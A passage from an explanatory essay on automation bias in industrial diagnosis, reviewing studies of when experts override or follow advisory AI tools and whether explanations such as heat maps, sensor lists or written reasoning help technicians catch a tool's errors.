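Suppose that a recent motor change precedes 60% of the cases in which something else is at fault and 5% of those in which the bearing is at fault. Then L is 12, the odds fall to about 0.47 to 1, and the probability of a bearing fault drops to 32%. The technician should measure the alignment before ordering anything. Now suppose that the technician only feels that the pump "sounds wrong", and has this feeling in 60% of the other cases and 30% of the bearing cases. Then L is 2, and the probability of a bearing fault is still 74%. Overriding the tool would usually be a mistake, although the feeling might justify a quick check. These percentages are invented, and few technicians could state the real ones, but the comparison shows why a definite memory can outweigh the tool's advice while a vague impression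 should not.

The clue also has to be information the tool doesn't already have. A technician who hears the pump shaking may be hearing the same vibration that the sensor has measured, in which case the tool's 85% already reflects it and the technician would be counting it twice. Smell is a safer example, because a vibration classifier can't detect it. Memory is becoming a weaker example, because a language-model assistant that receives the maintenance log may already have the motor change in its input. However, no system records what a fitter said in passing about the job at the end of a shift.

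Finally, the person has to interpret the clue correctly, which depends more on knowledge than on years of experience. A pump question in De Silva and colleagues' test shows how an expert can understand the same readings better than a language model. For two hours, a pump's pressure had been more than 4 psi away from its target while the output of the motor's drive stayed at its daily average. The official answer was that the pressure sensors needed attention, and the model wrote a fluent argument for it. An expert who reviewed the argument rated it 2 out of 10. A drive that works properly changes speed when the pressure is off target, so the expert suspected that the drive was in manual mode or that the control system had failed. Neither explanation was among the four options.

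Researchers have tested the defence in the field, though mostly outside industrial plants. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants could override an automated system's stocking decisions. According to *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), the overrides reduced profitability overall but improved it for products with growing sales and limited historical data. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) interprets this as a sign that the merchants' information advantage was greatest where the machine had little historical data. By the same logic, a technician's override deserves the most weight on a newly installed pump or an unusual fault, and the least on a common fault for which the classifier has thousands of examples. The technician may also have little experience of the new pump, so the advantage has to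 come from knowing how such machines work or from something they can observe on site.

People can also notice when a tool is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied trained staff who used a risk score to screen real calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it estimated the risk incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This suggests that their other information was good enough to reveal some of the score's errors.

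*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently override algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, which inflates detention rates. Like operators, judges have information that the algorithm lacks, since they see the defendant in court, but their overrides tend toward detention. An operator who expects blame for a seized pump and none for a needless shutdown might similarly lean toward shutting down, because of the blame rather than anything they had heard or smelled.

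Evidence from plants is thin. Lee and See cite a 1988 study of paper mills in which some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of the automation. A count of how often working operators override a diagnostic tool, and how often the repair crew then proves them right, would settle the matter, but such counts are hard to find. Some maintenance software could supply them. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) describes a system in which engineers correct recommendations they find unsuitable, and the system's developers use the corrections to retrain its models. These corrections can add some of what an engineer knows that is missing from the data, but they can also pass on an overconfident engineer's mistakes unless someone compares them with what the crew found when they opened the machine.

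## Whether expertise protects against automation bias

The veterans in Allen and Choudhury's experiment at an Indian technology company lost the benefit of a good tool because they preferred their own judgement. The same independence ought to help when a tool is wrong, and a plant that puts its most experienced operators in charge of one is counting on it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

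1. Experts would reach the right diagnosis on their own more often than novices would.
2. Because they know what the evidence should look like, they notice when advice conflicts with it.
3. Once they have noticed, they act on the evidence instead of the advice.
4. Experts therefore follow wrong advice less often than novices do.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, and a small formula shows how they combine. Take only the faults that the tool gets wrong. Let k be the share that a person would diagnose correctly alone, n the share of those in which they notice the conflict, and h the share of noticed conflicts in which they hold to the evidence. The share of wrong advice they correct is then

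b = k · n · h

Suppose an expert has k = 0.9, n = 0.7 and h = 0.9, and a novice has k = 0.4, n = 0.7 and h = 0.6. These figures are invented.

| On faults the tool gets wrong | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 90% | 40% |
| Right despite the wrong advice | 56.7% | 16.8% |
| Right diagnoses lost to the advice | 33.3 points | 23.2 points |
| Share of own right diagnoses lost | 37% | 58% |

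The expert ends up right far more often than the novice, but also abandons more correct diagnoses on the tool's advice, because the expert starts with more of them. A researcher who counts wrong final answers would report that expertise protects people, while one who counts correct answers overturned, as a share of all cases, could report the opposite from the same two people. Published studies use both measures, so some of their disagreement comes from what they count.

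### Do experts know the answer?

The first premise is true by definition if an expert is someone who can diagnose correctly. But researchers usually choose experts by job title or years of service, and self-described experience predicted test scores poorly among the nine practitioners in De Silva and colleagues' study.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) chose its experts by occupation, giving tutors and crowd workers the same questions about tutoring decisions. When the AI showed only its answer and that answer was wrong, the tutors got 66.0% of the questions wrong and the crowd workers 75.5%, a small difference that was narrowly significant (p = 0.034). Without any AI suggestion, the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly, so the tutors' advantage may have come from something other than knowing more answers, such as taking more care or being readier to disagree. Both groups made fewer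 mistakes without the AI, so the wrong advice harmed the tutors too.

### Do experts notice the conflict?

People who can diagnose a fault themselves may still miss a tool's wrong diagnosis of it. In the life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the tool misled many students about a fault that almost everyone working without it diagnosed correctly. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that experts are also susceptible. Their attentional theory would predict this, because an expert who has turned to other work is not using their expertise to check the tool's advice.

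A trial with nuclear operators suggests another way the second premise could fail. In spring 1991, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested DISKET, a rule-based diagnostic system from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, on a full-scale simulator of a pressurised-water reactor. *Effects on operators' problem solving behaviour* (Endestad, Holmstroem and Volden, 1992) reports that operators diagnosed disturbances better with the system than without it. Operators using DISKET also searched more directly and much less widely than those without it.

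A narrow search is efficient when the tool is right, and it probably explains part of the improvement. When the tool is wrong, the evidence against it may be somewhere the operator no longer looks. A technician who opens only the high-frequency part of the vibration spectrum after reading "bearing fault" will miss the peak at twice the rotation speed, even if they have the expertise to interpret it. The Halden result doesn't show how often this happens, because better diagnosis with the system's help doesn't show how operators would treat a wrong diagnosis.

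### Do experts act on it?

Medicine has the best evidence on the third premise, because researchers can show doctors old cases whose answers are known. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Fifteen had more than 15 years' experience and only two had less than five. Each person judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

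The AI reduced the average error, but the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one common genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, a person who had been correct alone followed the AI to the wrong side, while in 29 the AI moved someone from the wrong side to the correct one.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 changes as an automation-bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found across medical specialties. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among the cases where the AI was wrong. However, some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since a person who guesses 24% one week may well guess 27% two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task without the AI to measure this variation.

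More experienced staff moved less towards the AI's figure. A version of the weight of advice, which runs from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), averaged 0.51. Each step up in experience, from under five years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15, lowered the score by 0.06, a difference of 0.18 between the newest and the longest-serving staff. This only partly supports the argument that expertise protects against automation bias, because the score does not separate good advice from bad. A veteran who gives every suggestion less weight will make fewer mistakes with a bad tool but more with a good one.

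*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses four experiments in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI and then answered again. It measures two mistakes separately, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. The first measure covers cases where the doctor was right and the advice was wrong, and divides the odds of adopting the advice by the odds of keeping the right answer. The second covers cases where the doctor was wrong and the advice was right, and divides the odds of keeping the wrong answer by the odds of switching. On either measure, a value above 1 means that the mistake was more common than the right response.

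| Task and group | Giving in to wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (ECG), novices | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Heart traces (ECG), experts | 0.13 | 3.80 |
| Endoscopy videos, trainees | 0.28 | 1.67 |
| Endoscopy videos, specialists | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| Knee scans, specialists | 0.10 | 3.54 |
| Knee scans, sub-specialists | 0.06 | 6.40 |
| Spine X-rays, residents | 0.15 | 0.13 |
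| Spine X-rays, specialists | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Spine X-rays, sub-specialists | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The heart-trace figures come from 21 medical professionals who each read 20 traces with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The figures mean roughly that, when the advice was wrong, novices gave up four in ten of their right answers and experts one in eight. This looks like the protection the argument predicts, but the experts also rejected right advice almost four times as readily as they accepted it, while the novices accepted it about twice as readily as they rejected it. Campagner and colleagues calculated that the AI prevented one error in every three decisions for novices and one in every eight for experts.

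Campagner and colleagues count two groups as different only if the 95% confidence intervals around their scores don't overlap. By that strict rule, novices and experts differ in how often they rejected right advice (0.31 to 0.84 for novices, 1.71 to 8.42 for experts) but not in how often they accepted wrong advice (0.26 to 1.48 for novices, 0.04 to 0.41 for experts). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that expertise leads people to reject more right advice than that it protects them from wrong advice.

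The paper reports 330 clinicians in total, but its four groups add up to 314. Most of them (274) took part in the endoscopy experiment. Specialists there were slightly less likely than trainees to give in to wrong advice and slightly more likely to reject right advice, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the spine experiment, specialists gave in to wrong advice more than residents did, but it included only seven orthopaedic doctors and twelve images, too few to draw any conclusion.

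The knee-scan radiologists seem the most reluctant to accept the AI's advice, but they lost little accuracy by rejecting it. Working alone, they were right 79% of the time, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, the AI was right in only about 51% of their disagreements, so a radiologist who could not tell which disagreements to concede would have gained almost nothing by deferring to it. Operators who are about as accurate as their tool are in the same position. Rejecting correct advice does serious harm when the tool is clearly more accurate than the person, as it was for the novices reading heart traces.

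Earlier work on radiologists fits this pattern. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews that work and reports that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, while novices are easier to mislead.

### Licensed operators in a simulator

Reading medical images is very different from working in a control room. The most realistic evidence from a plant comes from a dispute over the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The idea is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people worse off when it fails, because they have lost track of what is going on. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies supported this idea, but hardly any of those studies had tested real operators on complex systems.

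Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for these trade-offs in licensed nuclear crews using a full-scale simulator. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system, by hand or with one of three levels of automation from a computerised procedure system. Their situation awareness rose with the level of automation. More automation did not make them worse at dealing with a failure, and their workload did not change as predicted. If the result holds, professionals avoid trade-offs that affect students.

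Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), four of the researchers behind the lumberjack effect, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a valve had failed in the experiment, while the computerised procedures kept working correctly. More help from procedures that work correctly should make a plant fault easier to manage. To test the lumberjack effect, the procedure system itself would have had to suggest a wrong step or miss something important.

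Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The awareness test, they argue, asked operators which plant measurements mattered most, and an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also point out that the crews' ratings suggested they felt more out of touch as automation increased.

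The objection about the valve is decisive for automation bias because Jamieson and Skraaning's crews never received wrong advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether their licences and training would have protected them from it. But Wickens and colleagues are defending their own theory, and they also had few studies of professionals using a faulty support system. They accept that the theory's application to real work remains an open question.

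Other simulator studies do not go as far. *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* (Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee, 1994) compared people who ran a simulated nuclear plant with and without a diagnostic aid. The aided group did better on malfunctions with several causes and on malfunctions they had not practised. The paper calls the participants operators, but they may have been trained volunteers, whom laboratory researchers also call operators. Either way, the aid was most useful where the users' own knowledge fell short, and on those faults users would also be least likely to notice that the aid was wrong.

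*How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, in Chemical Processing, describes a Center for Operator Performance study in which working operators used a high-fidelity simulator of the finishing end of an ethylene plant. The study tested better alarm management and automation that responds to an upset by itself. Neither gives the operator a diagnosis to believe or doubt, so even a strong result would be little evidence about automation bias.

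### Is a little knowledge the worst amount?

A third view is that people with no knowledge are wary, people with a lot are discerning, and people with a little are the easiest to mislead, because they know enough to feel confident but too little to see the limits. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, with five practice rounds with feedback followed by ten main rounds. In about 90% of the main rounds, they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and decided whether to switch. In the rest, chosen at random, they saw no recommendation and their first answer stood.

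The researchers scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about their familiarity with AI and whether they had used it or written code. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. They interpreted this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge overestimate it.

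The drop in switching at high scores is weaker than those figures suggest. Scores run from 0 to 1, but the highest anyone achieved was about 0.86 to 0.9. By the paper's coefficients, the chance of switching is about 19% at a score of 0.86, close to where it started, and falls to 16% only at a score of 1. The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. So in the model, more background in AI went with more switching for most people. The raw averages peak at a score of about 0.2, close to the average participant's, and fit the theory better.

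A more basic difficulty in applying the result to operators is that the scores measured background in AI, not skill at identifying aircraft. A technician who uses a chatbot at home but can't read a vibration spectrum would outscore a veteran who knows pumps perfectly but has no interest in computers. Horowitz and Kahn did measure skill at the task, through the practice rounds, and found a linear effect, with each extra correct answer lowering the chance of switching after AI advice by about one percentage point. But the participants averaged 2.65 correct out of five, when guessing would give 2.5, so hardly any of them were experts. The analysis also counted switches equally whether the advice was right or wrong, and the advice was wrong half the time.

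Allen and Choudhury's curve, which tracks experience in the work itself, bends the other way, with moderately experienced people gaining most from the tool. But the tool was usually right, so the experiment mostly rewarded accepting its advice. The same people may be the best users of a good tool and the most easily misled by a bad one, and neither experiment can rule that out.

### Why the studies disagree

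*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) offers the most useful clue, comparing studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant training on tasks unlike their work. Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.

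Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the literature comes from people who have no reason to check. This is plausible, and would explain why expertise looks most protective in comparisons across studies. But the experts in these studies differ from the crowd workers in motive as well as knowledge, so the survey can't show which of the two protects them. Its counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the nine studies with bias become ten when sorted. Studies of busy professionals are often small, and a small study that finds no bias is weak evidence of its absence.

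The next most important difference is probably how often the tool errs. In Campagner and colleagues' four experiments, the AI was wrong in 20% to 30% of cases, and the pathologists' AI made substantial errors on about half the images. Doctors who see doubtful advice that often have good reason to stay alert. Manzey and colleagues' students had seen 18 correct diagnoses in a row before the wrong one. An operator whose tool is right nine times in ten is closer to the students in this respect, even if the operator knows much more. No experiment here varied the error rate for both experts and novices, so this explanation rests on comparing very different tasks.

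In all four of Campagner and colleagues' experiments, doctors committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and the staff in Rosbach and colleagues' study did so two weeks before seeing it. Control-room operators often can't answer first, so experts' advantage could be smaller there than in these experiments.

Time pressure explains less of the automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues gave their staff ten seconds per image in half of the trials. Staff switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice in 19 of 280 cases, both with and without the countdown. With the countdown, they relied on the AI more (0.54 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1) and made larger mistakes, 27.8 points from the true figure instead of 19.4. Ten seconds for one image is milder time pressure than an alarm flood, in which each new alarm changes the problem.

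Stakes can't explain why the experiments disagree, because they were low in all of them. The doctors judged old cases, the nuclear crews used a simulator and the aircraft were hypothetical. The stakes may still be higher in a working plant, where a wrong diagnosis has consequences and somebody has to answer for it.

### The comparison that would decide it

None of the plant studies described here gave novices and experienced operators the same wrong diagnosis of the same fault. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) comes close. Ninety-two people, most of them chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant in four groups of 23, one of which had an AI support system. Participants rated their own expertise beforehand, and their ages ranged from 21 to 61. But the average age was 25, and the groups differed in the support they received rather than in their experience.

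A proper test would put trainees and long-serving operators from the same kind of plant through the same simulated faults. Some of each group would work without the tool, to measure k, the share of faults they can diagnose alone. The researchers would record which readings each person opened and ask what they had seen, to estimate n. The final actions would then show how often those who noticed the conflict acted on the evidence. The tool would have to be right on most faults, as a real one would be, so that the researchers could also count how often each group rejected good advice. They would need to test knowledge separately, because years of service are not a reliable measure of it.

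Such an experiment would need many more operators than past studies have recruited. If 40% of novices and 20% of experts followed a single wrong diagnosis, researchers would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing each person on several faults would lower that number, but participants would learn to distrust the tool with each additional wrong diagnosis.

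## Who can use an explanation

A technician who can read a vibration spectrum can still accept a wrong diagnosis because they never open the spectrum. An advisory tool could make this less likely by showing the reasons for its diagnosis. The technician then has to tell good reasons from bad ones, which depends on what they know.

### Four explanations of one wrong diagnosis

Here, an explanation is anything the tool shows as a reason for its advice. The "85%" beside "bearing fault" doesn't count, because it gives no reason to suspect the bearing rather than the coupling. The table shows what four common kinds of explanation might look like for the misaligned pump.

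| Kind | On the technician's screen | What could reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | A picture of the vibration spectrum with the high frequencies shaded red | A tall, unshaded peak at twice the speed of rotation |
| List of influential sensors | Pump vibration 0.5, bearing temperature 0.3, motor current 0.2 | Nothing on the list, which leaves out the maintenance log |
| Similar past cases | Spectra from three pumps on which crews replaced the bearing | The older spectra have no such peak |
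| Reasoned text | "Vibration has risen by half in a week and the bearing is warm, which suggests wear" | A link to the maintenance log, if the technician opens it |

Heat maps and sensor lists show which inputs most affected the tool's output. Developers often calculate the lists with SHAP and LIME, methods that estimate how much each input contributed. Similar cases usually come from the tool's training data. A written explanation is less closely tied to how the tool works. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that a language model's explanation supports its answer without necessarily reflecting how the model reached it. Fok and Weld think this matters little for a single decision, because a good reason helps the technician judge whether the bearing is at fault, wherever the reason came from.

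Every statement in these four explanations could be true. The extra load from the misaligned shaft may have warmed the bearing. The three earlier crews may have replaced bearings, perhaps ones that other misaligned shafts had worn out.

### The argument and its hidden premise

The argument for explanations is that they should reduce over-reliance without making people reject correct advice. A person who sees only "bearing fault" has to accept or reject the diagnosis without knowing the reasons for it. If the reasons are also shown, the person can accept the diagnosis when they are good and reject it when they are bad.

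This assumes that wrong advice comes with reasons the user can recognise as bad. Fok and Weld describe two ways this assumption fails. An explanation can be "plausible but wrong", like all four in the table. The tool can also be right for the wrong reason, as when it correctly reports a failing bearing but highlights an irrelevant part of the spectrum. A careful user may then reject a correct diagnosis.

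In 2021, Bansal and colleagues published an experiment with more than 1,500 people. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), participants who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendations, even wrong ones. Many researchers concluded that explanations simply make people more trusting.

### When a check is worth making

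Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In most earlier experiments, they reasoned, checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the problem, so people had no reason to check. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only when checking it is much easier than solving the problem unaided.

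In one study, 731 people recruited online had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced this over-reliance. The reduction was greater when the path was easier to follow, and also when people were paid for right answers.

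A line through a wall is an error that anyone can see. To apply the condition to a plant, it needs a term for what the user knows. Let W be the cost of a wrong diagnosis, t the share of the tool's advice that is right, and q the share of its mistakes that this user would correct by checking. A check is then worth making, compared with copying the tool, if

cost of check < W · (1 − t) · q

If a tool is right 85% of the time and a wrong diagnosis wastes eight hours of work, a novice whose checks correct half of the tool's mistakes should spend at most 36 minutes on a check. A technician who would correct only one mistake in twenty should spend less than four. A better explanation can shorten the check for both of them, but a person who would correct almost none of the mistakes gains almost nothing from checking, however quick it becomes.

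Fok and Weld reached a similar view in 2023 by reviewing the literature. They judged that the explanation let users verify the AI's answer in only five of 29 comparisons. In those five, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They also did better in three other comparisons, but there they did so even without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already known.

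Language models have since made written reasoning the most common kind of explanation, and Kim and colleagues tested its effect on 308 American adults. Participants answered obscure factual questions with the help of prepared AI responses. When the AI's answer was wrong, they agreed with it 78.2% of the time without an explanation and 82.8% with one. Explanations also increased agreement with right answers, from 67.2% to 78.2%, and made people much less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question.

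Links to sources worked better. When shown without an explanation, they reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and increased agreement with right ones to 73.4%, although people clicked a link only about 28% of the time. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* uses this experiment to distinguish features that make an answer easier to check from features that only make it look more authoritative.

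People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. In one case, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Readers can catch that error with simple arithmetic. Kim and colleagues warn that a contradiction may have no effect if people need specialised knowledge to notice it. For example, a veteran operator who never learned to read a vibration spectrum would not notice the contradiction in a report that a pump vibrates most strongly at twice its rotation speed and therefore has a worn bearing.

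A simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* suggests that even easy checks may not be enough in a group. When simulated users copied colleagues who accepted advice unchecked, making checks easier did not reduce the harm, but letting users see each other's checks did. Nobody has shown that control-room crews behave this way.

### When the fault is in plain view

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a 2021 experiment at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Forty-eight workers, with an average of 13.8 years of experience, each inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. About half of the workers,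 chosen at random, also saw a heat map that shaded the suspected defect.

The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards passed and the share of defective boards caught. Workers with the heat map reached 96.3%, and those with only the score reached 88.6%. The workers with the heat map caught 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% for the other group, and took no longer. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with the heat map also beat the AI working alone, which reached 95.6%.

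This is the most realistic industrial test of explanations described here, because experienced workers did a task very close to their own job. It is a weaker test of over-reliance, because the AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and rejecting three good boards. Workers with the heat map overruled 96.9% of these wrong verdicts and those without it overruled 86.4%, a difference of about half a board per worker. Workers with the heat map also overruled 1.4% of the correct verdicts, compared with 6.5% for those without it, a difference of about ten boards per worker. The heat map therefore helped mainly by reducing under-reliance.

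In a second experiment by the same team, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays with an AI's advice. A heat map raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but they overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong verdicts with it, compared with 57.7% without. The heat map made them more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, which improved their accuracy because the AI was usually right. Senoner and colleagues conclude that explanations help experts overrule wrong advice, but only the factory results support this.

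The difference probably comes from how easily people can judge what they see in the shaded area. A missing component on a circuit board is obvious next to a picture of a complete one, but a pale patch on an X-ray may or may not be a lesion. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of it, the workers gained almost as much from the heat map (6.3 points), because they needed little expertise to see the defect once they knew where to look.

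In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) varied the quality of a simulated AI's explanations, whereas the Siemens experiment didn't vary the quality of its heat maps. In two experiments, each with 30 people from a university's participant pool, they showed photographs of chocolate moulds holding 81 bars. An AI verdict of "faulty" or "okay" came first. In half of the trials with AI support, a red box also marked the supposed fault, but sometimes it marked a good bar. Participants had five seconds to decide. The table gives their error rates in the second experiment, which used only faults that were hard to see.

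| Mould and AI verdict | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, verdict "faulty", box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Faulty, verdict "faulty", box on a good bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Faulty, verdict "okay", no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Good, verdict "faulty", box on a good bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Good, verdict "okay", no box | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. Boxes cut the overall error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% because most of them were in the right place. But when a box marked a good bar on a faulty mould, more than half of the decisions were wrong. Eye tracking showed that this was because participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and looked at the real fault in 53.6% of trials instead of 74.9%.

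Over-reliance can't explain these errors, because anyone who copied the AI's verdict would have been right. Participants checked the box, found good chocolate and rejected the verdict along with the explanation. In Fok and Weld's terms, the AI was right for the wrong reason. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, reports that operators often don't separate the quality of an AI model from the quality of its explanations. Müller and colleagues add that checking only the box may have been sensible, since searching all 81 bars is slow. Two moulds in three were faulty, a far higher rate than on most production lines.

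The boxes didn't help when the AI missed the fault, because the AI had marked nothing, so an explanation attached to an alert can't prevent an omission error.

The chocolate results also add a term to the calculation for the pump. If checking leads a user to reject a share r of the tool's right advice, and a wrongly rejected diagnosis costs as much as a wrongly accepted one, the condition becomes

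cost of check < W · [(1 − t) · q − t · r]

If r is one in twenty, the novice who corrects half the tool's mistakes should now spend at most about 16 minutes on a check. For the technician who corrects one mistake in twenty, the right-hand side is negative, so the check does harm even if it takes no time.

### When the evidence needs interpreting

Diagnosing a machine usually means working out what several readings mean together, and a shaded area alone can't show this. In the closest experiment to the pump case, *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) tested a maintenance aid for a hydraulic system. They asked 24 chemical engineering students, ten of whom had worked in the process industry, to judge whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. The aid estimated the condition in each trial and was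 wrong in 8 of 48, because it had used the wrong sensors or given them the wrong weights. Depending on the trial, students saw the weight of each sensor, the if-then rules behind the estimate, both or neither.

None of the displays significantly changed students' trust, workload, confidence or speed, or how often they judged the component correctly or rejected a wrong estimate. This is weak evidence that explanations are useless. Each student saw only two wrong estimates per display, or 48 across the whole group, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

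The effort needed to check the aid's answer is a plausible reason for the result. The researchers had trained the students to work out the answer themselves by reading five sensor values, comparing each with a threshold and averaging the resulting probabilities. A student who had done this already had an answer to compare with the aid's, so the explanation saved no work. The unchanged response times fit this account. The researchers themselves suggest that they may have simplified the underlying model too much for its reasoning to be useful.

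Other work on sensor lists is also discouraging. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) studied people who build AI systems. Only two participants using SHAP and one using LIME found a fault that the researchers had planted. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey, argues that such lists make sense to data scientists but rarely give factory operators anything to act on. Its example is a fatigue monitor that identifies chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main signs of tiredness. The supervisor's dashboard shows a rising fatigue score, but not which job to change.

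The ideal test of what knowledge adds would give the same people the same explanations in a field they know and one they don't. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) came close with handwritten numerals. Its 96 English-speaking participants judged whether an AI had classified each numeral correctly, with the help of three similar examples from the AI's training data. Half the numerals were the familiar 0 to 9, and half were from Kannada, an Indian script the participants were unlikely to know. The AI was wrong on 43% of the items.

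Participants recognised 77% of the AI's mistakes on familiar numerals but only 43% on Kannada ones. They spent the same time on both, about 15 seconds, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the difference. They recognised almost 100% of its correct classifications on familiar numerals and 90% on Kannada ones. The three examples could show a newcomer what a Kannada numeral looks like, but not how far it can vary before it becomes a different one. A trainee comparing the pump's spectrum with three old ones has the same difficulty, since no two spectra are identical and the trainee doesn't know which differences matter.

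Because the same people judged both scripts, differences in motive between groups can't explain the gap. Ford and Keane write that the explanations did not improve people's ability to spot mistakes in the unfamiliar script, but everyone saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. People also practise reading numerals from childhood, and few technicians know any machine that well.

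### Who gains most

These experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. The heat map helped at Siemens because it showed workers where to find a defect that anyone would recognise. The boxes in the chocolate experiment helped for the same reason, but did harm when they drew attention away from the fault. Users of the hydraulic aid had to interpret readings, and its explanations did not clearly make that easier. Müller's (2024) review of 68 studies of heat maps on images, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found a similar division. Null results were more common than benefits. The convincing benefits came from tasks in which people needed to know where to look, and the maps helped less when the categories looked alike.

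Only one of those 68 studies examined subject expertise. It found that radiologists with more expertise benefited from finely detailed maps, while those with less did better with conventional colouring. There is therefore little evidence on who can use which explanation, and conclusions about technicians are mostly inference.

Fok and Weld draw on research on groups, which suggests that one member can convince another of a right answer only if the other knows enough to recognise it, even if they could not have found it alone. By this reasoning, explanations should most help technicians who would not think of misalignment themselves but could recognise it from the evidence. An expert who can read the spectrum in a minute would save little effort, and a beginner could not recognise the answer. This would fit Allen and Choudhury's finding that moderately experienced IT staff gained most from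 a tool that listed possible solutions, although that tool gave no explanations.

The right form of explanation also depends on the person. The recent graduate could use a heat map over the spectrum, because they would understand the significance of the unshaded peak at twice the rotation speed. The same heat map would be useless to the veteran, who needs the line in the maintenance log about the new motor. A tool that has diagnosed a bearing fault is unlikely to show the veteran that line, because its explanation is built to support its diagnosis.

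## Skill loss and skill that never forms

Technicians need knowledge gained from earlier faults to judge a tool's explanation. Advisory tools can limit that knowledge, because each fault a tool diagnoses is one that a technician might otherwise have worked out unaided. The effect could take years to appear, long after the plant has decided that the tool works.

### Losing a skill and never gaining one

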